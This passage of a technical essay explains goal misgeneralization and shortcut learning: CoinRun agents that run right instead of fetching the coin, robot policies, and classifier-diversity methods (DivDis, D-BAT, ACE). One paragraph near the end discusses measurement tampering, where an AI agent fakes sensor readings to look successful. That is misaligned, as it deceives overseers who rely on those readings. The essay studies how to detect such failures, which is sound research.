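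A small share of exceptions isn't always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses three maze games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies on a dish, and the test puts the cheese and the dish in different places, much like the duck in the meadow. With ordinary training, agents learned to seek the cheese once about 1% of the training levels separated it from the dish. The share had to reach about 10% in a game where the cheese usually lies in the top left corner, and in one with keys and chests.

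As in the bird example, the explanation is that training tolerates some error. If a level is worth at most 1 point and the two goals call for different behaviour in 1% of the training levels, a policy that follows the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 points per level on average, and training may stop before correcting it.

To remedy this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues train the agent more on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that goes to the dish falls short only when the cheese is somewhere else, so those levels come up more often. The strongest version of the method worked in all three games at every nonzero share of such levels they tried, down to 0.001%. But that version calculated the best possible score exactly, which is rarely feasible outside small games. When there were no such levels to start with, the method worked only if it could create some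 by editing other levels.

It is hard to guess which feature an agent will follow when the training data leave the choice open. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials where the red line blocked the way, so it followed colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross, then let them choose between pairs of objects in new mazes. For these agents, shape mattered more than colour. They had never had to choose between two objects in training, yet a single score for each object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the others. Agents that trained on one object and then on another still favoured features of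 the first, so someone who inspects only the latest training data could miss the reason for a choice.

The same failure occurs in robots that follow instructions. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) further trained π0, a general-purpose robot model, on one task filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they asked for the second task from viewpoint A, the robot did the first. It succeeded in 20% of trials when the tasks and viewpoints were swapped. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, it succeeded in 75%, although the training data still didn't include the swapped pairs.

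They measure the correlation between task and viewpoint on a scale from 0 to 1. For two sets of recordings that share no tasks or viewpoints, it is

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety (the entropy, in bits) of tasks and of viewpoints within each set. With one task and one viewpoint per set, C is 0 and the correlation is complete. With two equally common tasks and two equally common viewpoints in each set, C is 4 and the correlation falls to 0.5. This assumes that tasks and viewpoints vary independently within a set. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 in simulation but gave each task its own viewpoint, success on new pairs dropped to zero.

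These problems persist in 2026. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recombined positions and colours in a coffee-making task. The robot model GR00T-N1.6 followed 100% of the instructions that named a position but only 5% of those that named an attribute such as colour, because the word "red" triggered a learned movement regardless of what was in the scene. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) concludes that more data reduces such shortcuts only when it adds the relevant variation.

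### A frame with the coin in mid-level

Suppose the character is halfway through a CoinRun level and a coin comes into view on a ledge, with no end wall in sight. Suppose also that a tenth of the training frames show the end of a level, with both coin and wall, and the rest show neither.

| Representation | Coin in mid-level | Coin beside the end wall |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and end wall jointly | 0 | 0.1 |
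| Coin and end wall separately, frequencies multiplied | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Coin alone | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| End wall alone | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The new frame is improbable only under the joint description. Multiplying the separate frequencies makes it nine times more probable than the frame in which every training level ended. A list of the objects present contains nothing new, and neither does a set of local patches, unless the patches are large enough to include both the coin and the wall. Under a description that covers only walls, ledges and monsters, this is an ordinary mid-level frame. In the raw image, the coin is a few pixels out of 64 × 64.

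*Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) tested an early novelty detector for agents on CoinRun, but the coin was still at the far right in the unfamiliar levels. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) moved the coin in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on the usual levels and an expert on levels with moved coins. The first agent then played the moved-coin levels, and the expert chose the next action whenever a warning score crossed a threshold.

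They first tried scores based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action. These helped a little, but the agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when the coin appeared.

Trinh and colleagues' novelty detector was Deep SVDD, a network that learns to map training frames into a small sphere and scores a new frame by its distance from the centre. They applied it once to raw frames and once to the agent's internal features. Both versions beat the uncertainty scores, though the raw-frame version only barely, and neither beat asking at random moments. With the agent's features, they found no link between the requests and the appearance of a coin.

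To see how much improvement was possible, the researchers trained two helpers on the test levels, which a real deployment wouldn't allow. Each learned when to hand control to the expert, and both collected far more coins than the other methods. The table shows how often each helper handed over control.

| What the helper saw | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frames | 11.4% | 0% |
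| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper with raw frames asked because of the coin. The other tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. That is plausible, since nothing in training required the agent to tell the coin from the wall, but asking near ledges could also just have been easier to learn. They could have settled the question by training a small classifier to detect the coin from those features, as Kirichenko and colleagues did for the birds with a new last layer.

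### When a concept splits

Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of Aligned AI, calls this kind of change model splintering. A concept that was clear in training splits into several when the features that defined it separate. In the original levels, the coin, the wall and the right-hand end were all in the same place, which was also where the reward was. When the coin moves, these become different places, and the training data can't show which of them keeps the reward. Many new situations don't cause splintering. For example, a level with an unfamiliar background still has only one place that fits the old concept.

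Concept extrapolation means extending a learned concept safely to such a situation. An agent must first produce the candidate extensions, here "get the coin" and "go right", then either choose between them or act in a way that serves both. Lee and colleagues do the same with classifiers. Armstrong and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to use this approach in reinforcement learning.

Aligned AI's agent uses its own Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), which the company has also applied to images. After the usual training, the agent went through four steps.

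1. It explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly moving right, and stored the images from the first 50 time steps. It received no reward there.
2. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate rewards. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
3. A person saw one image that scored highly under each candidate and picked the one that showed the intended goal.
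4. The agent trained for 100,000 more time steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

A "prudent" version skipped the human answer and maximised the average of the two candidates.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with one human answer | 71.70% |

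Armstrong and colleagues also show a level in which the ACE agent turns back for a coin behind it, while the standard agent keeps jumping against the wall. Accidental hits can't explain that. But only the ACE agent had practised on levels with moved coins, so some of the gain may come from practice. No agent trained on moved coins with the true reward, so it's hard to tell how close 71.70% is to the best possible. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how the two candidate goals were found. Strictly, the paper's claim to use no new reward information holds only for the prudent agent, because the human answer is one bit of information about the reward.

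ACE also needed examples of the new combination in advance. Langosco and colleagues' 2% of levels with moved coins included rewards and ACE's 50 levels did not, but in both cases someone already knew that the coin could move. Fortune (2023) reported that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many levels and that the company was aiming to need none.

### Pausing too often, or not at all

An agent that stops whenever something looks new wastes time, but one that doesn't notice when two goals diverge carries on competently towards the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues argue that this can be worse than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one only causes accidents. If following the wrong goal does as much harm as 100 pauses, pausing to ask is worthwhile whenever more than one alarm in 100 is real. An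 agent could therefore tolerate many false alarms, provided that the real ones also come in time. Trinh and colleagues' uncertainty scores came too late, when the agent had already run past the coin.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 ways for an agent to decide when to hand control to an expert, across 19 environments. Each step of expert help reduces the agent's reward by a fraction of the average reward per step. When the deduction equals the full average, an agent that always hands over control earns a total reward of about zero. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a near-optimal policy that had trained on the test conditions.

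Trinh and colleagues' agent had to ask for help repeatedly, because the expert's help lasted only one step and the agent learned nothing from it. The ACE agent asked one question about the goal, and the answer held for all later levels. That is the main advantage of an ambiguity signal over a novelty signal, but it depends on having both goals among the candidates. If a network's features do omit the coin, none of the rules it can express compete with "go right", so it has no ambiguity to ask about.

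If an agent is simple enough, a person can spot the problem before testing it on a new level. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. The agent trained with the goal always in one corner, and a reader could see from the tree that it would fail if the goal moved. When the goal moved in a test, the agent got stuck. After training on randomised levels, it solved them.

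### Was "go right" a mistake?

The CoinRun agent arguably did nothing wrong. In training, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward, and running right is simpler. A person who had watched 100,000 such levels might conclude that the aim was to get to the end, as in many platform games. Langosco and colleagues accept most of this argument. They say the training signal leaves the goal underspecified, so misgeneralisation is unavoidable if the learning method's built-in preferences don't match the intended behaviour. The game's designers said the aim was to collect the coin, but the agent had only the reward to indicate the goal.

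The objection is right about where the fault lies, but the designer still has a problem. Someone who deploys the agent needs to know that the training data allowed two goals, and they can't tell this from watching the agent run competently to the right.

The objection also fails when the training data distinguish the two goals. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner game, some training levels placed the cheese away from the corner, but agents trained on them still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent likewise kept using the corner as a guide when the cheese was placed at random within a region around it, until that region was quite large. In both games, "go to the corner" was no longer a correct description of what was rewarded, but following it earned almost as much reward as following the correct one.

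## Classifiers trained to disagree: measuring ambiguity on new combinations

In CoinRun a person can guess the candidate goals, and in the bird example we could list every rule that fits. A neural network can express far too many rules to list. Researchers therefore train a few classifiers on the same labels and treat an input as ambiguous if the classifiers disagree on it. This works only if the classifiers differ in the same ways as the rules that fit the data.

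### A pair that is new but no longer ambiguous

A small example shows what a complete calculation would give. Suppose a classifier scores each picture by adding a weight for the bird to a weight for the background:

score = w(bird) + w.

A positive score means "waterbird" and a negative one "landbird". Before training we know nothing about the four weights, for waterbird, landbird, water and land, so we treat them as independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Any picture's score therefore has mean 0 and variance 2. The variance left after training measures how much the rules that fit the training data still disagree about a picture, so it can serve as an ambiguity signal.

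The training data begin with a waterbird on water, which scores +1, and a landbird on land, which scores −1. A waterbird on land shares one weight with each of them. Its covariance with each training score is 1, and each training score has variance 2, so both count for half:

prediction = ½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0

variance = 2 − ½ − ½ = 1.

The training data have halved the ambiguity without favouring either label. They have also made the labels of the two missing pairs depend on each other. The scores of the two training pictures add up to the sum of all four weights, and so do the scores of the two missing pairs. Since the training scores add up to 0, the scores of the missing pairs must too. A classifier that labels the duck in the meadow a waterbird therefore has to label a landbird on water a landbird. Of the four rules that fit the original table, only "follow the bird" and "follow the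 background" remain.

Now the classifier also sees a landbird on water, with a score of −1. The score of a waterbird on land follows by arithmetic:

(waterbird on water) + (landbird on land) − (landbird on water) = 1 − 1 + 1 = +1.

The variance is 0. The training data still contain no waterbird on land, so a novelty signal based on the joint table is as high as before, but the label is no longer ambiguous.

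| Training pictures so far | Waterbirds on land seen | Bird weight plus background weight | One separate weight per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0, variance 2 | 0, variance 2 |
| Waterbird on water, landbird on land | 0 | 0, variance 1 | 0, variance 2 |
| The same, plus landbird on water | 0 | +1, variance 0 | 0, variance 2 |

The last column shows a classifier with a separate weight of variance 2 for each of the four cells. Because the cells share no weights, the variance for a waterbird on land stays at 2 until the classifier is trained on one. For this classifier, the ambiguous combinations are the new ones. Mixing the two designs by adding a cell weight with variance 0.1 to the bird and background weights gives an intermediate result, a prediction of +0.83 with variance 0.36 after three pictures.

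The additive form approximates some real networks fairly well, including the Waterbirds classifiers that Kirichenko and colleagues tested. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) assumes the same form in its theory, with one part of the score for the true feature and one for each misleading feature.

The example assumed that the classifier was equally likely to rely on bird or background. Suppose instead that the bird weights have variance 0.1 and the background weights keep variance 1, because the background is easier to learn. After the two matched pictures, the prediction for a waterbird on land is −0.82 with variance 0.18, or "landbird" with a probability of about 97%. The ambiguity signal has nearly disappeared, although the data are the same and the bird rule still fits them.

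### Why ordinary ensembles agree

The usual way to get several classifiers is a deep ensemble. One trains the same network several times, with different random starting weights and the examples in a different order, and measures how much the results differ. A common measure is

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is the entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two labels. If one network gives the duck a 99% chance of being a waterbird and another gives it 1%, the average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network alone has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92. If both say 50%, or both say 99%, the disagreement is 0.

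This formula does not compare an input with the training inputs, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out in a study of networks that replace engineering simulations. The spread of an ensemble's predictions therefore increases on an unfamiliar input only if its members happen to give different answers there. If they have all converged on much the same solution, the spread is narrow even when their shared answer is wrong.

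Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give a reason to expect such convergence. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly using that feature alone. In one of their artificial data sets, every coordinate predicts the label perfectly, but one coordinate needs only a single piece to separate the two classes, while each of the others needs several.

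To find out which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers replaced a coordinate's values with values from random examples. Doing this to the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, but doing it to all the complex ones had no effect, even when there were 249. The networks could have learned the complex coordinates, because they did so perfectly once the researchers removed the simple one.

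The same thing happened with pictures that stack a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digits, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. Networks even relied on a simple coordinate that allowed 95% accuracy rather than several complex ones that allowed 100%.

Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues proved it for a small network on one artificial task, and *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves it for another. On the data sets Shah and colleagues proposed, even an ensemble of independently trained networks ignored every complex feature. Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles improve accuracy in practice by combining several simple but noisy features, such as colour and texture.

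Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. They removed the mismatched pictures from the training set, so that bird type and background were perfectly correlated. An ordinary ensemble of two classifiers then got 34.8% of the worst group right. Using a few extra labels to pick the better of the two gave 36.0%, so the two classifiers differed little.

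This also affects active learning, where a model's uncertainty decides which inputs people label next. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) points out that a model relying on a misleading feature is confidently wrong on pictures where that feature and the intended one predict different labels, so the pictures whose labels would correct the model end up low on the list.

Ordinary ensembles do sometimes disagree strongly. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) sorted handwritten digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and coloured the images by class. They trained ensembles of three networks and tested them on plain images of zeros, which were not in the training data. When the colour matched the class in all or nearly all training images, the networks confidently gave conflicting answers for most of the zeros. Without the colours, few zeros produced full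 disagreement.

A plain zero has neither a familiar shape nor a familiar colour, so networks that rely on colour have no familiar cue and may well guess differently. Given a 5 in the colour of the 7–9 class, they would presumably all classify it by colour and agree. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that misleading features need not cause disagreement, because all the networks may learn the same one.

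One can go back to listing the rules when the models are simple enough, but not with neural networks. *REALITrees* (2026) finds all the decision trees that predict nearly as well as the best one and looks for inputs on which they disagree.

### DivDis: answers that carry no information about each other

Three methods train neural classifiers to disagree with each other. They all need a second, unlabelled set of inputs in which the features sometimes appear in new combinations, such as photographs of each kind of bird on both backgrounds.

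Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis (short for "diversify and disambiguate"), gives one network several final layers, or heads, that each produce their own answers, and minimises three quantities together.

1. Each head's error on the labelled pictures.
2. The mutual information between the answers of each pair of heads on the unlabelled pictures.
3. The difference between each head's mix of labels on the unlabelled pictures and the mix one expects, so that a head can't just call them all landbirds.

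The mutual information is

Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) · p(b) ) ],

where p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled pictures to which one head gives label a and the other gives label b. It is 0 if knowing one head's answer tells us nothing about the other's.

If the heads were trained to give opposite answers and one followed the background, another could contradict it on every unlabelled picture by reversing the background rule, without using the bird at all. Requiring independence excludes this, because the second head's answers would be completely predictable from the first's.

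After training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads disagree. A person labels the top few (16 by default), and the head that is most accurate on them becomes the classifier. On the fully correlated version of Waterbirds, DivDis scored 82.4% on the worst group, with a spread of 1.9 points, while the ordinary ensemble scored 34.8%. With four labels, it did better than two methods that retrain on 128 labels. Sometimes a person can choose a head without any new labels. On the stacked pictures of digits and vehicles, a map of the influential pixels showed that one head used the digit and the other used the photograph, so someone who knows that the photograph matters can choose the right head from a single training picture.

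### D-BAT: one classifier after another

D-BAT (diversity-by-disagreement training) trains its classifiers in sequence. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train classifier A in the ordinary way, so it will usually learn the easiest feature. Classifier B then has to fit the same labels while keeping this penalty low on the unlabelled inputs:

penalty = −log [ p_A(0) · p_B(1) + p_A(1) · p_B(0) ],

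where p_A(0) is the probability that A gives label 0. The expression in square brackets is the probability that A and B give different labels if each draws its label independently. The penalty is 0 when they are certain to differ.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a setting much like the four-cell table. Two features always match in training, and A follows one of them. If the unlabelled data include examples where the features don't match, B learns to follow the other feature.

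In the D-BAT experiments, ordinary classifiers trained on coloured digits, where colour predicted the digit perfectly, got only 12.3% right when tested on digits with random colours. D-BAT got 90.2% right. For pictures of cars and trucks stacked with digits, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3% when the unlabelled pictures resembled the test pictures, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled pictures showed other things, such as frogs and cats.

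They also used the disagreement to detect new categories. After training on five categories of CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary ensembles often gave photographs from CIFAR-100 a confidence above 0.9, while most D-BAT confidences stayed below 0.7. But D-BAT had been trained to disagree on unlabelled photographs from the other five CIFAR-10 categories, which were also unfamiliar objects. This shows that ambiguity training can produce a novelty signal if the unlabelled inputs contain the right kind of novelty.

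### ACE: disagreement on a chosen share

The ACE algorithm produced the two candidate goals for the CoinRun agent. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for image and text classifiers. This version finds the unlabelled inputs on which two classifiers already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently there.

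1. Classifiers A and B both learn to fit the labelled data.
2. For every unlabelled input, ACE calculates the probability that A says 0 and B says 1, and the probability that A says 1 and B says 0.
3. It selects the inputs with the highest probability of each kind of disagreement. The number selected depends on an assumed minimum share of inputs on which the true rules differ.
4. Training moves A and B towards those opposite labels on the selected inputs and leaves all other unlabelled inputs alone.

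The program repeats steps 2 to 4 as training continues, and by default the share grows from 0 to the assumed minimum. For two classifiers, the loss on the unlabelled data is

L = (1/k₀₁) Σ_{i in T₀₁} [ ℓ(0 | xᵢ, A) + ℓ(1 | xᵢ, B) ] + (1/k₁₀) Σ_{j in T₁₀} [ ℓ(1 | xⱼ, A) + ℓ(0 | xⱼ, B) ].

T₀₁ is the set of selected inputs that A should label 0 and B should label 1, and k₀₁ is the number of inputs in it. T₁₀ and k₁₀ are defined the same way with the labels swapped. ℓ(0 | x, A) is the negative logarithm of the probability that A assigns to label 0 for input x.

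Let 0 mean "landbird" and 1 "waterbird". For the duck in the meadow, suppose A gives "landbird" a probability of 0.6 and B gives "waterbird" 0.7. The probability of this disagreement is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If that is high enough for ACE to select the picture, it adds 0.51 + 0.36 = 0.87 to the sum, and training can reduce this to 0.10 by raising both probabilities to 0.95. For a duck on a pond, both classifiers might give "waterbird" a probability of 0.9. The probability of the same disagreement is then only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so ACE will probably not select the picture, and training will not push the classifiers to disagree on it.

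Confident labels push each classifier's boundary into regions of the network's internal representation with few inputs. Daniels and colleagues consider this an advantage because they assume that the boundaries between human concepts also run through sparse regions. Which regions are sparse depends on the representation, so the two classifiers that ACE finds also depend on it.

### How often the features come apart

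Daniels and colleagues define the mix rate as the share of unlabelled inputs on which the candidate rules disagree. With birds and backgrounds, this is the share of unlabelled pictures in which the bird and background don't match. They ask at which mix rates the true pair of rules, here "follow the bird" and "follow the background", gets the lowest possible loss.

| Method | Lowest loss on the unlabelled data | Mix rates at which the true pair gets it |
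|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Answers independent of each other | 0.5, if the labels are balanced |
| D-BAT | Different answers on every input | 1 |
| ACE | Confident disagreement on the selected inputs | Any, if each kind of disagreement is at least as common as assumed |

Suppose 10% of the unlabelled pictures show a mismatch, half of each kind, and the labels are balanced. The bird rule and the background rule agree on 90% of the pictures, and their answers have 0.53 bits of mutual information. DivDis could reduce its loss by making its heads differ on pictures where bird and background match. D-BAT would give each matched picture an infinite penalty if both classifiers were certain. ACE with an assumed minimum of 0.1 selects only the mismatched pictures, and its loss is 0. With a minimum of 0.5, at least four fifths of the pictures it selects are matched.

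The experiments mostly support this. Daniels and colleagues trained the methods on six data sets with complete correlations, including Waterbirds, celebrity faces and pairs of sentences. They varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1 and averaged the accuracies for the intended and misleading features. ACE with a minimum of 0.1 beat the other methods at a mix rate of 0.1 but got worse as the rate rose. ACE with a minimum of 0.5 was the best method at rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates. DivDis had its own best results at 0.5, and D-BAT at 1.

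They also propose a way to choose the minimum without labels. The loss on held-out data should stay about the same as the minimum rises, until the minimum passes the true mix rate and ACE starts forcing disagreements that aren't there. This signal was very strong on artificial data sets and moderate on real ones. But the researchers chose the cut-off for a noticeable rise in loss using the true rates and test results, and the procedure needs many training runs.

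### Results on Waterbirds

They also tested the original version of Waterbirds, where a few training birds are on the wrong background. The table shows percentages and their spread between runs. The last column shows how well the pair's other classifier identified the background.

| Method | Worst group | All test images | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, minimum 0.5 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 |
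| DivDis | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 |
| ACE, minimum 0.1 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 |
| Ordinary training | 51.1 ± 10.2 | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 |
| D-BAT | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 |

ACE's lead over DivDis on the worst group is 3.2 points, well within DivDis's spread, so it is weak evidence that ACE is better there. The difference in the last column is much clearer, and that column matters more for an ambiguity signal, because the classifiers will disagree on the mismatched pictures only if one of them has learned the background.

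The choice of minimum made a bigger difference than the choice between ACE and DivDis. With a minimum of 0.1, ACE did barely better on the worst group than ordinary training. Half of the Waterbirds test images are mismatched, so 0.5 happens to be the right minimum, but someone with a new set of photographs wouldn't know what fraction were mismatched.

These numbers also depend heavily on the set-up. Lee and colleagues reported 85.6% for DivDis on the worst group when tuning for that group, and 81.0% when tuning for average accuracy. Daniels and colleagues used no labels from the target pictures for tuning. If labels for bird and background are available, group DRO and a retrained last layer both score far higher than anything in the table.

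Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on measurement tampering, where an AI agent may fake the sensor readings that are supposed to show a good outcome. "The outcome is good" and "the readings look good" agree on trusted examples but can disagree elsewhere. A specialised method that uses the untrusted readings was best on both of two benchmarks for small language models. ACE came within a point of its AUROC on one benchmark and clearly beat the simple baselines on the other. ACE had no access to the untrusted readings, so it might still help when tampering leaves no trace in them.

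### The unlabelled data and the pretraining

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, which predates the ACE paper, tested how much DivDis and D-BAT depend on the unlabelled data. In a two-dimensional example with straight boundaries, it proves that D-BAT recovers the true rule when the misleading rule is always wrong on the unlabelled data (a mix rate of 1), and that a sequential version of DivDis does so when the misleading rule is wrong half the time (a mix rate of 0.5). Daniels and colleagues derive the same values. On the stacked digits and vehicles, accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the mix rate moved away from each method's best value. Adding classifiers or changing the weight on the disagreement term did not recover the lost accuracy.

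The choice of network and pretraining mattered about as much. The best choice beat the second-best by 10 to 20 points, and accuracy on ImageNet didn't predict the ranking. On the fully correlated Waterbirds, DivDis scored 49.4% on the worst group with the second-best choice, compared with the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported with their own network and pretraining. With three, four or five heads instead of two, it scored between 48.4% and 51.7%.

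The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. Given the same labelled pictures, D-BAT scored 89.2% with a simple fully connected network and 56.7% with ResNet18 on one unlabelled set. On another, the simple network scored 55.4% and ResNet18 scored 77.0%.

The study also proves that diversity alone can't guarantee a good rule. For n new inputs, there are always 2n − 1 rules that do no better than chance, even though any two agree on at most half the inputs. The bird example has two missing pairs, so n is 2 and there should be three such rules: "follow the background", "waterbird if either suggests it" and "waterbird only if both suggest it". All three fit the training data, and any two agree on at most one of the missing pairs. The background rule gets both pairs wrong, and each of the others gets one right. A method that found these three would have a very diverse set but would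 miss the correct rule, "follow the bird".

So these methods succeed when the network already prefers features that people care about and the methods only have to bring out a few of them. The preference that makes an ordinary ensemble agree still affects them. Pagliardini and colleagues accept this and aim for one of the few simplest rules, not necessarily the simplest.

### Disagreeing about the wrong thing

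Daniels and colleagues caution that classifiers can satisfy the training objective by disagreeing over an unrelated feature while still fitting the labelled data. Pagliardini and colleagues describe how this could happen. If the unlabelled pictures are easy to tell from the labelled ones, perhaps because they come from a different camera, B can follow the same feature as A on the labelled pictures and give the opposite answers to A on the unlabelled ones. Whether the two disagree then depends only on which camera took the picture.

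The other caution is that ACE depends on a good estimate of the mix rate. For future work, Daniels and colleagues suggest running a novelty detector on the unlabelled inputs and using the share it flags as the estimate. They warn that the detector must not flag inputs that come from a new setting but on which the features still agree.

Suppose the labelled pictures all show birds in daytime against matching backgrounds. Among the unlabelled pictures, 10% show a mismatch, and another 40% show matched birds at night. A detector that responds to both mismatches and darkness flags half of the unlabelled pictures, although the mix rate is 0.1. If ACE's minimum is set to 0.5, at least 40% of the unlabelled pictures must be selected even though their birds and backgrounds match. These are likely to be the night pictures, because darkness separates them cleanly from the labelled data. One classifier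 could then label a duck on a pond at night a landbird, even though the bird and the water both indicate "waterbird".
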